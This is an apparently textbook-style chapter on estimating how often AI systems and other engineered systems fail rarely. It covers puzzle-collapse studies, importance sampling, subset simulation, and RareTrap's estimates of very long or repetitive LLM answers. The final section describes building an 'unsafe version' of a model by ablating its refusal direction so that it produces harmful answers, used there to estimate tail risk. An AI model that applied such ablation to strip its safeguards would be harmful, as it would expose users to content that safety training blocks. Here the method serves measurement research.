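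Rewording a language model's input can move the boundary, just as it can change how often the model gives harmful answers. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 models to multiply 7,869 by longer and longer numbers. They then told the smaller model, Flash, to rewrite the numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place. With this prompt, Flash was more accurate than the larger model, Pro, was with the plain prompt.

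### No shared index

Researchers don't share a single index of boundary instability. Feldt and Dobslaw present a family of measures that depends on the chosen distances. Karr and colleagues propose three other measures: the number of other labels among the neighbours, neighbour similarity, and the number of changes needed to reach the boundary. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, look for the difficulty level at which accuracy falls most steeply.

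These measures aren't interchangeable, though another field may have a standard index. Utsho and colleagues' measure, for instance, finds where a fall is steepest but doesn't show that the fall is abrupt, since even a gentle decline has a steepest point. Testers who report a figure for boundary instability should therefore give its formula, step and units, and report abruptness separately from movement.

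### Puzzles that models suddenly fail

The best-known claim of a cliff in language models comes from Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made harder step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers and restacking blocks.

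The researchers collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, allowing the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens (pieces of words) per answer. A simulator checked every move, and an answer failed if it contained one wrong move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which need 31 moves, but the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which need 127 or 255. In River Crossing, they mostly failed with three or more pairs, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write out less of their reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

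Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the models had received zero on impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues then limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs. The correction removes part of the reported collapse, but not the failures at three pairs.

Lawsen also argued that the models hit output-length limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 82,000, so the 64,000-token limit could explain failures only from about 13 disks. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came earlier and suggested that the models cut their answers short before reaching the limit, citing one that wrote it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. But with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came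 around move 40 or 50 of 255, which stopping early doesn't explain. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested up to eight disks with a 30,000-token limit, found that no answer was cut off, and concluded that token limits were not the main cause of failure.

In a small trial, Lawsen asked models to write a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi rather than list the moves themselves, and the programs were nearly always correct. The models could evidently produce the method, but writing a program doesn't require them to carry out 32,767 moves without an error.

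*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running 10 trials per setting. When asked to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which keeps each answer short, the model still struggled with about eight or more disks. In River Crossing, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, a setting that leaves very few ways to succeed. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and bisecting on it could give a meaningless answer.

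The point of collapse also depends on how the model generates text. Models normally pick each token partly at random. When Shojaee and colleagues turned this randomness off for DeepSeek-R1, the model collapsed at 4 blocks instead of 30 in the block puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse moved only from 9 disks to 8.

The same pattern appears in newer models. Utsho and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 on nine puzzles, among them Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high on easy puzzles but fell abruptly, often by more than 50%, once difficulty passed a threshold that differed between puzzles. Those thresholds may not apply to later models.

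### Accuracy on longer inputs

Accuracy can also fall as the input gets longer, but the evidence that it falls abruptly is weaker. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models answering questions about documents at input lengths of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss in accuracy was 10.4 percentage points and the mean was 12.4. Three Llama models each lost more than 26 points, while one model lost none. Much of the decline came from invented answers. For example, GLM 4.5 Air made up answers about things that weren't in the documents 3.4% of the time at the shorter length and 12.4% at the longer one.

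Testing at only two lengths can't show whether the decline is gradual or sudden. A loss of 10.4 points could be a steady 0.1 points per 1,000 tokens, or it could all happen at 100,000 tokens. The advice to users would differ, since only a sudden drop would give them a clear maximum length.

*Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports a sudden drop. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrong content, fell from about 0.55 to 0.3 past a critical length within a 128,000-token window. Before treating this as a general limit, a tester should repeat the measurement on other tasks and check that the longer documents don't also have harder questions.

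### When small errors look like a cliff

All-or-nothing scoring can make a small, constant error rate look like a collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, its probability of completing T moves without a mistake is p^T. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles T.

| Disks | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% of moves are right |
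|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

The first model seems to collapse between six and eight disks, even though it is as reliable on the last move as on the first. Cutting the error rate per move to a tenth raises the 50% point by just over three disks.

This undermines Utsho and colleagues' proposal that a model that really reasons should decline gradually, while an abrupt collapse points to shallow pattern matching. Their own paper uses the formula p^T to explain why success in the Tower of Hanoi collapses sharply, and a careful person with a 1% chance of a slip per move would produce the same curve.

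Real models don't follow p^T exactly. Lawsen objects that it assumes a model can't notice and correct its mistakes, and Raju and Netrapalli found that a formula of this kind fits their data poorly. They suggest instead that small errors in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens it uses, build up together as the task gets longer. The model gives a wrong answer when the total passes a threshold. For a task of length c, this gives

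accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. The number r reflects the noise per token, and q is roughly the number of directions in which the model can go wrong. If q is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three models. In their Tower of Hanoi task, they supplied a simple method and asked for the first c moves of a 10-disk puzzle. Accuracy collapsed as before, and the formula fitted the decline well. They attribute the collapse to an accumulation of small errors rather than a failure of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues saw similar failures when they supplied a method, but took them as evidence of a basic limitation in following logical steps.

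The good fit shows that a gradual process is enough to produce the collapse, but it doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause. A version of the formula, in which errors build up more slowly with length, fitted about as well. The formula also failed completely for ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro until the researchers made the model follow a fixed method.

A collapse caused by scoring can still matter to a user. If a robot arm has to carry out all 255 moves, a plan with one illegal move may be useless. All-or-nothing scoring is right for that use, but not for deciding whether the model's ability changes suddenly at eight disks.

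### Coarse steps and small samples

Coarse steps have a similar effect. The Tower of Hanoi has no size between seven and eight disks, so the solution length jumps from 127 moves to 255. Raju and Netrapalli avoided this by asking for only the first c moves, which let them choose any length.

Small samples can also create an apparent cliff or exaggerate a real one. Suppose the true success rate is 60% at one size and 50% at the next. With 10 trials at each size, the observed rate has about a 13% chance of falling by 40 points or more. With 200 trials at each, the number Raju and Netrapalli usually ran, a drop that large would almost never happen. A score of zero also leaves the true success rate uncertain. If a model fails all 25 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 11%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 10 failures in 10 attempts, it could be as high as 26%.

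A tester whose results seem to show a sudden drop in success rate should first confirm that every task has a solution and that no answer was cut off. The tester should next score individual moves as well as whole answers, and add task sizes on either side of the drop. The tester should then collect new answers at those sizes, because the steepest of many observed drops is probably steep partly by chance. If the new success rates still fall much faster than expected from the error rate per move, something other than the scoring is making the model fail.

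## Estimating the probability of a rare failure

A system's **failure probability** is the chance, under the reference distribution, that its severity score passes the failure threshold. For the braking car on dry roads, we calculated a probability of 0.00024 from a formula for the stopping distance and a normal distribution of speeds. If speed is the only condition, a tester without the formula can find the boundary by bisection and get the same figure. With dozens of conditions, the boundary is too complicated to describe, so the tester has to estimate the probability from a sample of runs.

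### Plain random sampling

The simplest method is to draw N inputs from the reference distribution, run the model on each and divide the number of failures by N. If the true probability is p, each run has a variance of p(1 − p), so the standard deviation of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np)

When failures are rare, the relative error of the estimate depends only on Np, the number of failures expected in N runs. With 100 expected failures the relative error is 10%, and with four it is 50%. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, give the rule of thumb that estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ with a 10% error takes 10ʳ⁺² runs.

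| What the tester estimates for the braking car | Probability | Runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Failure in a wet encounter | 0.054 | about 1,750 |
| Failure in any encounter | 0.0029 | about 34,000 |
| Failure in a dry encounter | 0.00024 | about 417,000 |

In the table, wet roads account for 92% of the car's failures, so a team that knows how often it rains can test wet roads separately and estimate most of the failure probability with 1,750 runs. Only the dry-road failures then need a more efficient method.

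In *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, Zuev (2015) uses the formula above to show that the error of plain sampling doesn't depend on the number of input conditions. This is a great strength because a random sample, unlike a grid of tests, doesn't have to grow as the tester adds conditions. Plain sampling also makes no assumptions about the shape of the failure region, so engineers often use it to check other methods.

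### When no test fails

A sample of 1,000 dry encounters usually contains no failures, and dividing zero by 1,000 gives an estimated probability of zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the standard warning against this estimate to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events doesn't mean there is no risk. The problem is common in medicine, where a new treatment may have complications that no patient has suffered yet.

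The tester can calculate an upper bound instead. If the failure probability is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the **rule of three**. After 1,000 clean runs, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the car fails in fewer than 3 dry encounters in 1,000. This bound is correct, but it is about 12 times the actual rate. The bound rises to about 4.7/n if one run fails and about 6.3/n if two fail.

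To plan a test, engineers choose a reliability R and a confidence C, then solve Rⁿ = 1 − C for n, the number of runs needed without a failure. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies this approach, which is typical of mechanical and electrical engineering, to machine-learning models that sort inputs into two classes. Showing 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence takes 2,995 runs without a failure, and showing 99.99% with the same confidence takes 29,956.

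A good system can easily fail such a test. The car would have to complete about 12,500 clean runs to show that its dry-road failure probability is below 0.00024. Because its true probability is 0.00024, it has only a 5% chance of doing so. A manufacturer who wants an 80% chance of passing needs a car whose failure probability is about one-thirteenth of the limit.

The runs also have to be independent draws from the reference distribution. A thousand frames from one video of one pedestrian are closer to one test than to 1,000. The rule cannot show that the failure rate is below 3/n, which would require either more data or an extrapolation with its own assumptions.

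### Importance sampling

**Importance sampling** draws inputs from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then corrects for having done so. Let π(x) be the probability density of input x under the reference distribution and q(x) its density under the new one, called the proposal. Each failure counts not as 1 but as a weight w(x) = π(x)/q(x), and the estimate is

p ≈ (1/N) × the sum of w(xᵢ) over the runs that fail

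If the proposal produces a certain crash 500 times as often as real driving does, each such crash counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every kind of failure that the reference distribution can.

Suppose the tester draws dry-road speeds from a normal distribution with mean 25.5 m/s instead of 15, and keeps the standard deviation at 3. About half of the runs now fail. A failure at 25.5 m/s has a weight of 0.0022, and one at 30 m/s, which is far rarer in real driving, has a weight of 0.00001. About 400 runs give a relative error of 10%, compared with 417,000 for plain sampling.

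That comparison flatters the method, because the tester placed the proposal exactly at the boundary. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, give the ideal proposal, which is the reference distribution restricted to the failures:

q*(x) = π(x)/p if x fails, and 0 otherwise

Every draw from q* would be a failure with a weight of exactly p, so a single run would give the right answer. But writing down q* requires knowing p, so in practice programs start with a rough proposal and use the results so far to adjust it in stages towards q*.

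A badly chosen proposal distribution can be worse than none. If the tester wants as many crashes as possible and draws speeds with a mean of 30 m/s and a standard deviation of 1 m/s, nearly every run ends in a crash.

| Speed at failure | Weight with mean 25.5, standard deviation 3 | Weight with mean 30, standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25.5 m/s | 0.0022 | 18 |
| 26 m/s | 0.0012 | 1.2 |
| 27 m/s | 0.00038 | 0.010 |
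| 28 m/s | 0.00012 | 0.00021 |
| 30 m/s | 0.000011 | 0.0000012 |

Nearly half of the car's real dry-road failures happen between 25.5 and 26 m/s, but there is only about a 3% chance that any of 1,000 draws from the second proposal falls in that range. If none does, the estimate is usually about a quarter of the true probability. A single draw at 26 m/s adds 0.0012 to the estimate, which is five times the true probability. The method is still correct on average because a few very high estimates offset the many low ones, but a tester who runs it once will probably get a low one.

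Statisticians call this weight degeneracy. A common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals the number of failing runs if all their weights are equal and falls towards 1 if one weight dominates. With the second proposal, the effective sample size is usually below 10 for 1,000 crashes, so the tester would know that something was wrong.

Gao and Karniadakis report that the usual proposals converge slowly when failures are very rare, because their tails are thin, like those of the second proposal above. Estimates can also become unstable when there are several separate failure regions. To address this, they mix in a second, heavy-tailed distribution, which occasionally draws inputs far from the rest, and reduce its share as the search settles.

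### Subset simulation

Importance sampling needs a proposal distribution close to the failures, whereas **subset simulation** starts from ordinary inputs and moves gradually towards the failures. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published it in 2001 to estimate how often earthquakes would wreck tall buildings and bridges. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the idea to an older technique called importance splitting.

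Zuev explains the principle with coins. Getting ten heads in a row is rare, with a probability of 1/1,024. But getting one head is common, and so is getting a second after the first. The rare probability is the product of ten common ones, each equal to 1/2. In general, if F is the failure and F₁, F₂, … are milder events, each containing the next and the last containing F, then

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | Fₘ₋₁)

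where P(F₂ | F₁) is the chance of F₂ given that F₁ has happened. The tester doesn't choose the milder events in advance. They come from the severity score, with cutoffs that the program sets as it goes.

For the braking car, the score can be the stopping distance minus the 60 metres available. The tester first draws 1,000 dry-road speeds from the reference distribution, ranks the runs by score and keeps the worst 10%. In these runs, the car is travelling faster than about 18.8 m/s and stops with less than 25 metres to spare. The program then generates new speeds above 18.8 m/s, in proportion to how often they occur in real driving, until it has 1,000 again. It keeps the worst 10% of those and repeats the process until the cutoff would pass the failure threshold.

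| Level | Cutoff | Margin at the cutoff | Share of this level's runs beyond it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 m/s | 25 m | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 22.0 m/s | 14 m | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 24.3 m/s | 5 m | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 25.5 m/s (the boundary) | 0 m | 0.24 | 0.00024 |

These values assume no sampling error. In practice, the cutoffs and the final share would vary somewhat. The first level takes 1,000 runs. Each later level reuses the 100 runs kept from the previous level and adds 900, so the total is 3,700.

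To find the relative error, we can apply the formula for plain sampling to each level and add the squared errors. The first three levels each contribute 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009, and the last contributes 0.76/(0.24 × 1,000), or about 0.003. The sum is 0.030, and taking the square root gives a relative error of 17%. Plain sampling would need about 138,000 runs to reach the same error.

The advantage grows as failures become rarer. Estimating a probability of one in a million takes six levels and 5,500 runs, with an error of 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs for the same error.

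But 17% is a minimum that holds only if the samples within a level are independent, and after the first level they aren't. Because the boundary at 18.8 m/s is unknown, the program can't draw directly from the speeds above it, so it takes small steps from the runs it has kept. These steps form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each value depends on the previous one. Suppose the current speed is 20 m/s and the program proposes 21 m/s. The new speed is 0.54 times as common in the reference distribution, so the program accepts it with a probability of 54%. It then runs the car and checks that the score is still beyond the cutoff. If it proposes 18 m/s, the car stops too comfortably, so the program rejects the step and counts 20 m/s a second time.

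Because of the small steps and repeated values, 1,000 samples contain less information than 1,000 independent ones. If they are worth only 250 independent samples at each level after the first, the relative error rises from 17% to about 31%. Plain sampling would need about 44,000 runs to match that error, which is 12 times as many as subset simulation, rather than 37 times. The surest way to measure the real error is to repeat the whole procedure several times and compare the estimates.

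### Failures the samples never reach

Subset simulation finds failures by following the severity score upwards, so it can miss a failure region that the score doesn't lead to. Suppose a software fault stops the car from detecting anyone when it is moving at less than 5 m/s. This adds 0.00043 to the dry-road failure probability, for a total of 0.00067.

At 6 m/s the car still stops with more than 50 metres to spare, so the scores give no sign of the fault. There is a 65% chance that none of the first 1,000 speeds is below 5 m/s. If so, the program discards all the slow runs at the first level, can't get back to them in small steps, and reports about 0.00024, roughly a third of the true value. If the first 1,000 runs do include a slow crash, the program keeps it, and the estimate tends to be too high because one crash in 1,000 is more than the region's true share.

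Missing a failure region leaves its probability out of the estimate, so the usual error is to underestimate the probability of failure, which is the dangerous direction. Importance sampling has the same weakness. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, describe a hybrid of the two methods in which a single proposal distribution moves towards the best sample found so far. This distribution can settle on one group of failures and undersample the others. Their alternative runs several proposal distributions at once to keep the samples spread out.

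The effective sample size doesn't show whether the proposal has missed a failure region, since the weights can be well balanced within the one region it has found. Repeated searches are a better check, as they are for boundaries. If five searches gave estimates of 0.00024 and a sixth gave 0.0012, that would strongly suggest that the sixth had found a failure region the others missed.

### Severity scores that mislead

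The multiplication in subset simulation is valid only if each level contains all the failures, which won't be true if the score is unrelated to the danger. Suppose the tester scores each run by the pedestrian's height, which doesn't affect braking. The program keeps the tallest 10% three times, and each time it discards 90% of the failures along with 90% of the other runs. The car still fails in 0.00024 of the remaining runs, so the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.00024, a thousand times too low. In practice the estimate would usually be zero, because 1,000 runs at the last level would probably contain no failure.

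A pass-or-fail score is also useless until the first failure appears, because every safe run gets the same value. If a score's failure threshold is wrong and near misses count as failures, the estimate is too high.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, found an error of that second kind when estimating how often small random changes to an image would make a classifier of handwritten digits give a wrong answer. As a reference, they tried a million random changes to each of 100 images and found an average failure probability of 0.0040. Conventional subset simulation, with settings taken from an earlier tool, gave 0.0096, which is 2.4 times the reference value. It wrongly reported failures for 70 of the 100 images.

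SCARCE replaces the handwritten score with one learned from examples. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, arranged so that failures and normal cases form separate groups. The new score, called a ruler, measures how close an image is to the group of failures. One version of the ruler uses the Mahalanobis distance, which also appeared in the calculation of plausible pairs of speed and sighting distance. Subset simulation then proceeds as before, with cutoffs on this score.

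Wang and colleagues screened a catalogue of rulers on 50 images and tested the best five on the other 100. All five gave an average between 0.00402 and 0.00403. Their mean absolute error was about 0.000011 to 0.000015, roughly 400 to 500 times smaller than the conventional method's 0.0057. They wrongly reported failures for 20 to 37 images and missed at most two.

The conventional method's error came from its settings, which the researchers describe as miscalibrated, not from subset simulation in general. The failures also weren't very rare. Plain sampling can estimate a probability of 0.004 to within 10% in about 25,000 runs, so the experiment shows that a learned score can be accurate, but it doesn't show that the score saves work when the failure is one in a million. Fitting the score also requires labelled examples of failures, which are hard to get when failures hardly ever happen.

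### Tied scores

Even a good score can cause problems if many runs get the same value. Suppose a reviewer grades a chatbot's answers for harmfulness from 1 to 10, and 20% get a 6 and 4% get more than 6. The cutoff for the worst 10% then falls among the answers graded 6.

- If the program continues with every answer graded 6 or above, 24% of answers qualify. Multiplying by 0.1 makes the estimate 2.4 times too low.
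- If it continues only with answers graded above 6, 4% qualify. Multiplying by 0.1 makes the estimate 2.5 times too high.

*Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables* (Walter, 2015) shows that when the random variable is discontinuous, the usual estimator doesn't converge to the true probability, however many samples the tester draws. The simulation can also stall at an intermediate level or return zero.

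The simplest repair is to multiply by the share that actually qualifies, 0.24 or 0.04, instead of the intended 0.1. Walter derives exact corrections for a version of the method that raises the cutoff one score at a time. If the program keeps only samples strictly above the cutoff, the estimate is a product over all the distinct scores it passes:

p ≈ (1 − r₁/N) × (1 − r₂/N) × …

where N is the number of parallel sequences of samples and rᵢ is the number of times the i-th score appears in them. Without ties, every r is 1 and the usual formula returns. Another of Walter's estimators breaks ties with an extra random number, which restores the accuracy the method has with continuous scores. The tester doesn't need to know in advance whether there will be ties, because the corrected and ordinary estimates agree if there are none.

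### Very long and repetitive answers

Subset simulation is hard to apply to language models because there is no natural distribution of prompts to sample from and no obvious way to take a small step from one prompt to the next. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a solution to both problems, called RareTrap. The method needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose internals are secret.

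RareTrap builds its prompts with the help of a second, usually small, language model. Every language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The program draws 200 random numbers z from a standard normal distribution and converts them into a point for each of the prompt's 40 positions:

e_ℓ = μ + C^(1/2) Q R_ℓ z

Here μ is the average of the helper model's embeddings and C is their covariance, so the points spread in roughly the same directions as real tokens. Q is a fixed random matrix that maps the 200 numbers into the larger embedding space, and R_ℓ is a fixed random rotation for position ℓ. The program replaces each point with the nearest token, joins the tokens into text and sends it to the model under test.

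The random numbers z determine the whole prompt, so the method has an exact reference distribution. A small change to z moves every point slightly and may change only a few tokens, so subset simulation can take small steps. But the tokens don't have to form a sentence, so the prompts may not resemble anything a user would type.

Eshra and colleagues looked for two behaviours that waste computing power:

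- **Over-generation** is an answer of at least 20,000 tokens.
- **Degenerate repetition** depends on how many of the answer's sequences of two, three and four tokens are distinct. If D₂, D₃ and D₄ are those shares, the score is 1 − D₂D₃D₄, and the threshold is 0.99. An answer passes it if, for example, only a fifth of its sequences of each length are distinct.

The researchers tested ten models whose parameters anyone can download, along with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They set the ten open models to always choose the most likely token, so a given prompt always produced the same answer. They began with 200 prompts and stopped there if at least 20 showed the behaviour, which happened in 16 of 40 cases. Otherwise, they extended the sample to 1,000 prompts and ran subset simulation with 900 new prompts per level. No case involving the open models took more than four levels.

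The tests used two prompt distributions for each model, one from the small model Qwen3-0.6B and the other from the tested model's own embeddings. For the two models marked with an asterisk, the second distribution came from Qwen2.5-0.5B instead.

| Model | Very long answers, Qwen3-0.6B prompts | Very long answers, other prompts | Repetitive answers, Qwen3-0.6B prompts | Repetitive answers, other prompts |
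|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 99.5% | 44.5% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0% | 35.0% | 22.5% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9.0% | 1.9% | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B* | 7.2% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 0.09% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 30.5% | 6.4% | 48.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.6% | 0.39% | 2.3% | 0.73% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.93% | 54.5% | 1.8% | 57.5% |
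| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 0.33% | 0.61% | 0.04% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning* | 0.13% | 0.67% | 5.7% | 0.61% |

Some of these failures aren't rare. Phi-4-reasoning ran past 20,000 tokens on each of its first 200 prompts, whichever distribution they came from. Some models generated statements that they were confused or stuck, or that they should ask for clarification, but then continued.

The researchers measured only over-generation for the two commercial models, using the Qwen3-0.6B prompts. They left the providers' usual randomness on, so these estimates reflect chance in the answers as well as in the prompts.

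| Model and reasoning effort | Threshold | Cutoffs on the way | Share of the last level beyond the threshold | Estimated probability | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 tokens | 3,706 | 13.1% | 0.0131 | 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 tokens | 878; 1,719; 8,118 | 33.5% | 0.000335 | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 tokens | 492; 1,022; 2,243 | 23.3% | 0.000233 | 3,700 |

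The Sonnet estimates took the same number of levels and runs as the dry-road example, so their relative error is also at least 17%.

At the 20,000-token threshold, GPT-5.4's rate is 39 times Sonnet's, but the two models weren't tested under the same conditions. GPT-5.4 ran at a higher reasoning setting, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Sonnet. If we assume that blocked prompts never produce long answers, Sonnet's rate on the remaining 27% is about 0.0012, which reduces the ratio to about 11. The failures also look different to users. In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used up all the tokens, so the user would have received no text.

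Eshra and colleagues checked RareTrap against plain random sampling in four cases, two for each behaviour, and ran RareTrap five times per case. The average of the five runs always fell within the 95% confidence interval from plain sampling, as did most of the individual runs. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in these comparisons and don't claim to have validated much smaller estimates.

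Their results suggest that the estimate from a single run can be off by more than the minimum error. They also raised the length threshold for four models. Any answer that reaches 100,000 tokens has also reached 20,000, so the probability can't rise with the threshold. Yet the estimate for Nemotron-Nano-9B rose from 0.0093 at 20,000 tokens to 0.015 at 100,000, and the estimate for Qwen3-14B rose from 0.0039 at 20,000 to 0.0076 at 32,768. Sampling error is the likely cause, unless the researchers also drew new random matrices, which would have changed the prompts.

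Ties are another source of error, and the paper acknowledges that RareTrap doesn't correct for them. Two values of z can give the same prompt, and two answers can have the same length. At each level, RareTrap keeps everything at or above the cutoff and multiplies by exactly 0.1, so ties at the cutoff should make its estimates too low. In one test with 100 random numbers per prompt instead of 200, the cutoff for Qwen3-14B stayed at 275 tokens for two levels in a row. Multiplying by 0.1 for the level where the cutoff didn't rise would have made the result ten times too low. The test used 5,500 runs, but the researchers reported no probability for it.

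The choice of prompt distribution affects the estimates far more than any of these errors. Eshra and colleagues say that changing it shifts the estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. The largest shift in their main results is a factor of 59, for very long answers from Nemotron-Nano-9B. Prompt length also affects the estimates. For Qwen3-14B with the Qwen3-0.6B prompts, the estimated probability of a very long answer fell from 0.010 with 20-token prompts to 0.00086 with 80-token prompts.

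The researchers warn that their figures don't estimate how often these behaviours occur in deployment, because changing the prompt distribution changes the failure rate, just as moving the braking car to a rainier town does. They recommend comparing models on one fixed distribution, which is fair to the models but doesn't guarantee that the comparison will hold on another. Qwen3.8-27B and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning gave repetitive answers about equally often on the Qwen3-0.6B prompts (5.0% and 5.7%), but the Nemotron model did so seven times as often as Qwen3.8-27B on the Qwen2.5-0.5B prompts.

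## Forecasting rare failures of a deployed language model

A language model can fail because someone types an unusual prompt, or because it gives an unusual answer to an ordinary one. Chatbots normally pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Most of the RareTrap tests switched this randomness off, so they measured only how rare the prompts were.

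If the braking car's sighting distance varies from run to run, the same test can have different outcomes, just as a chatbot can respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose the car always drives at 15 m/s on a wet road, where it needs 36.2 metres to stop, and its sighting distance has a mean of 60 metres and a standard deviation of 6 metres. It then fails about once in 28,000 runs, so a tester who repeated the test 1,000 times would very probably see no failure. For a language model, a prompt's **elicitation probability** is the chance that a single sampled response to it shows a specified behaviour.

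Two chatbots can have the same overall failure rate for different reasons. Suppose one fails every time on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the others, while the second has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each time it answers any prompt. Engineers can't tell them apart by sampling one answer per prompt. They may be able to find the prompts that make the first chatbot fail and fix those failures, but anyone who asks the second chatbot the same question 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one failure.

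Even very rare failures matter when a model is heavily used. If one answer in a million is a failure, a service that gives a million answers a day will fail once a day on average, although about 37% of days will pass without a failure. At a billion answers a day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour nobody saw during development is therefore likely to become prominent after release.

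### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a test can miss when it collects only one answer per request. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, to five fairly small models without trying to get around the models' safety training. They first collected one answer per request, always choosing the most likely token, and then 10,000 with the usual randomness. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

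| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000, not the share of answers that were harmful. Still, the single-answer test is a poor way to compare the models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have the same score in the first column, but Llama was worse after 10,000 answers.

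Counting this way also makes the result very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of the requests. The Olmo result suggests that the judge made fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Even if all of Olmo's failures were false alarms spread evenly over the requests, the judge's error rate would be only about one in 50,000.

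### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Generating ten thousand answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, with an unsafe version of the model as the proposal distribution. To make this version, they found the direction in which the model's internal activity differed between harmful and harmless requests. They then partly removed that direction during generation, which weakens the model's tendency to refuse and needs no retraining. Each answer that the judge labels harmful gets a weight of p/q, where p and q are the answer's probabilities under the original and unsafe versions.

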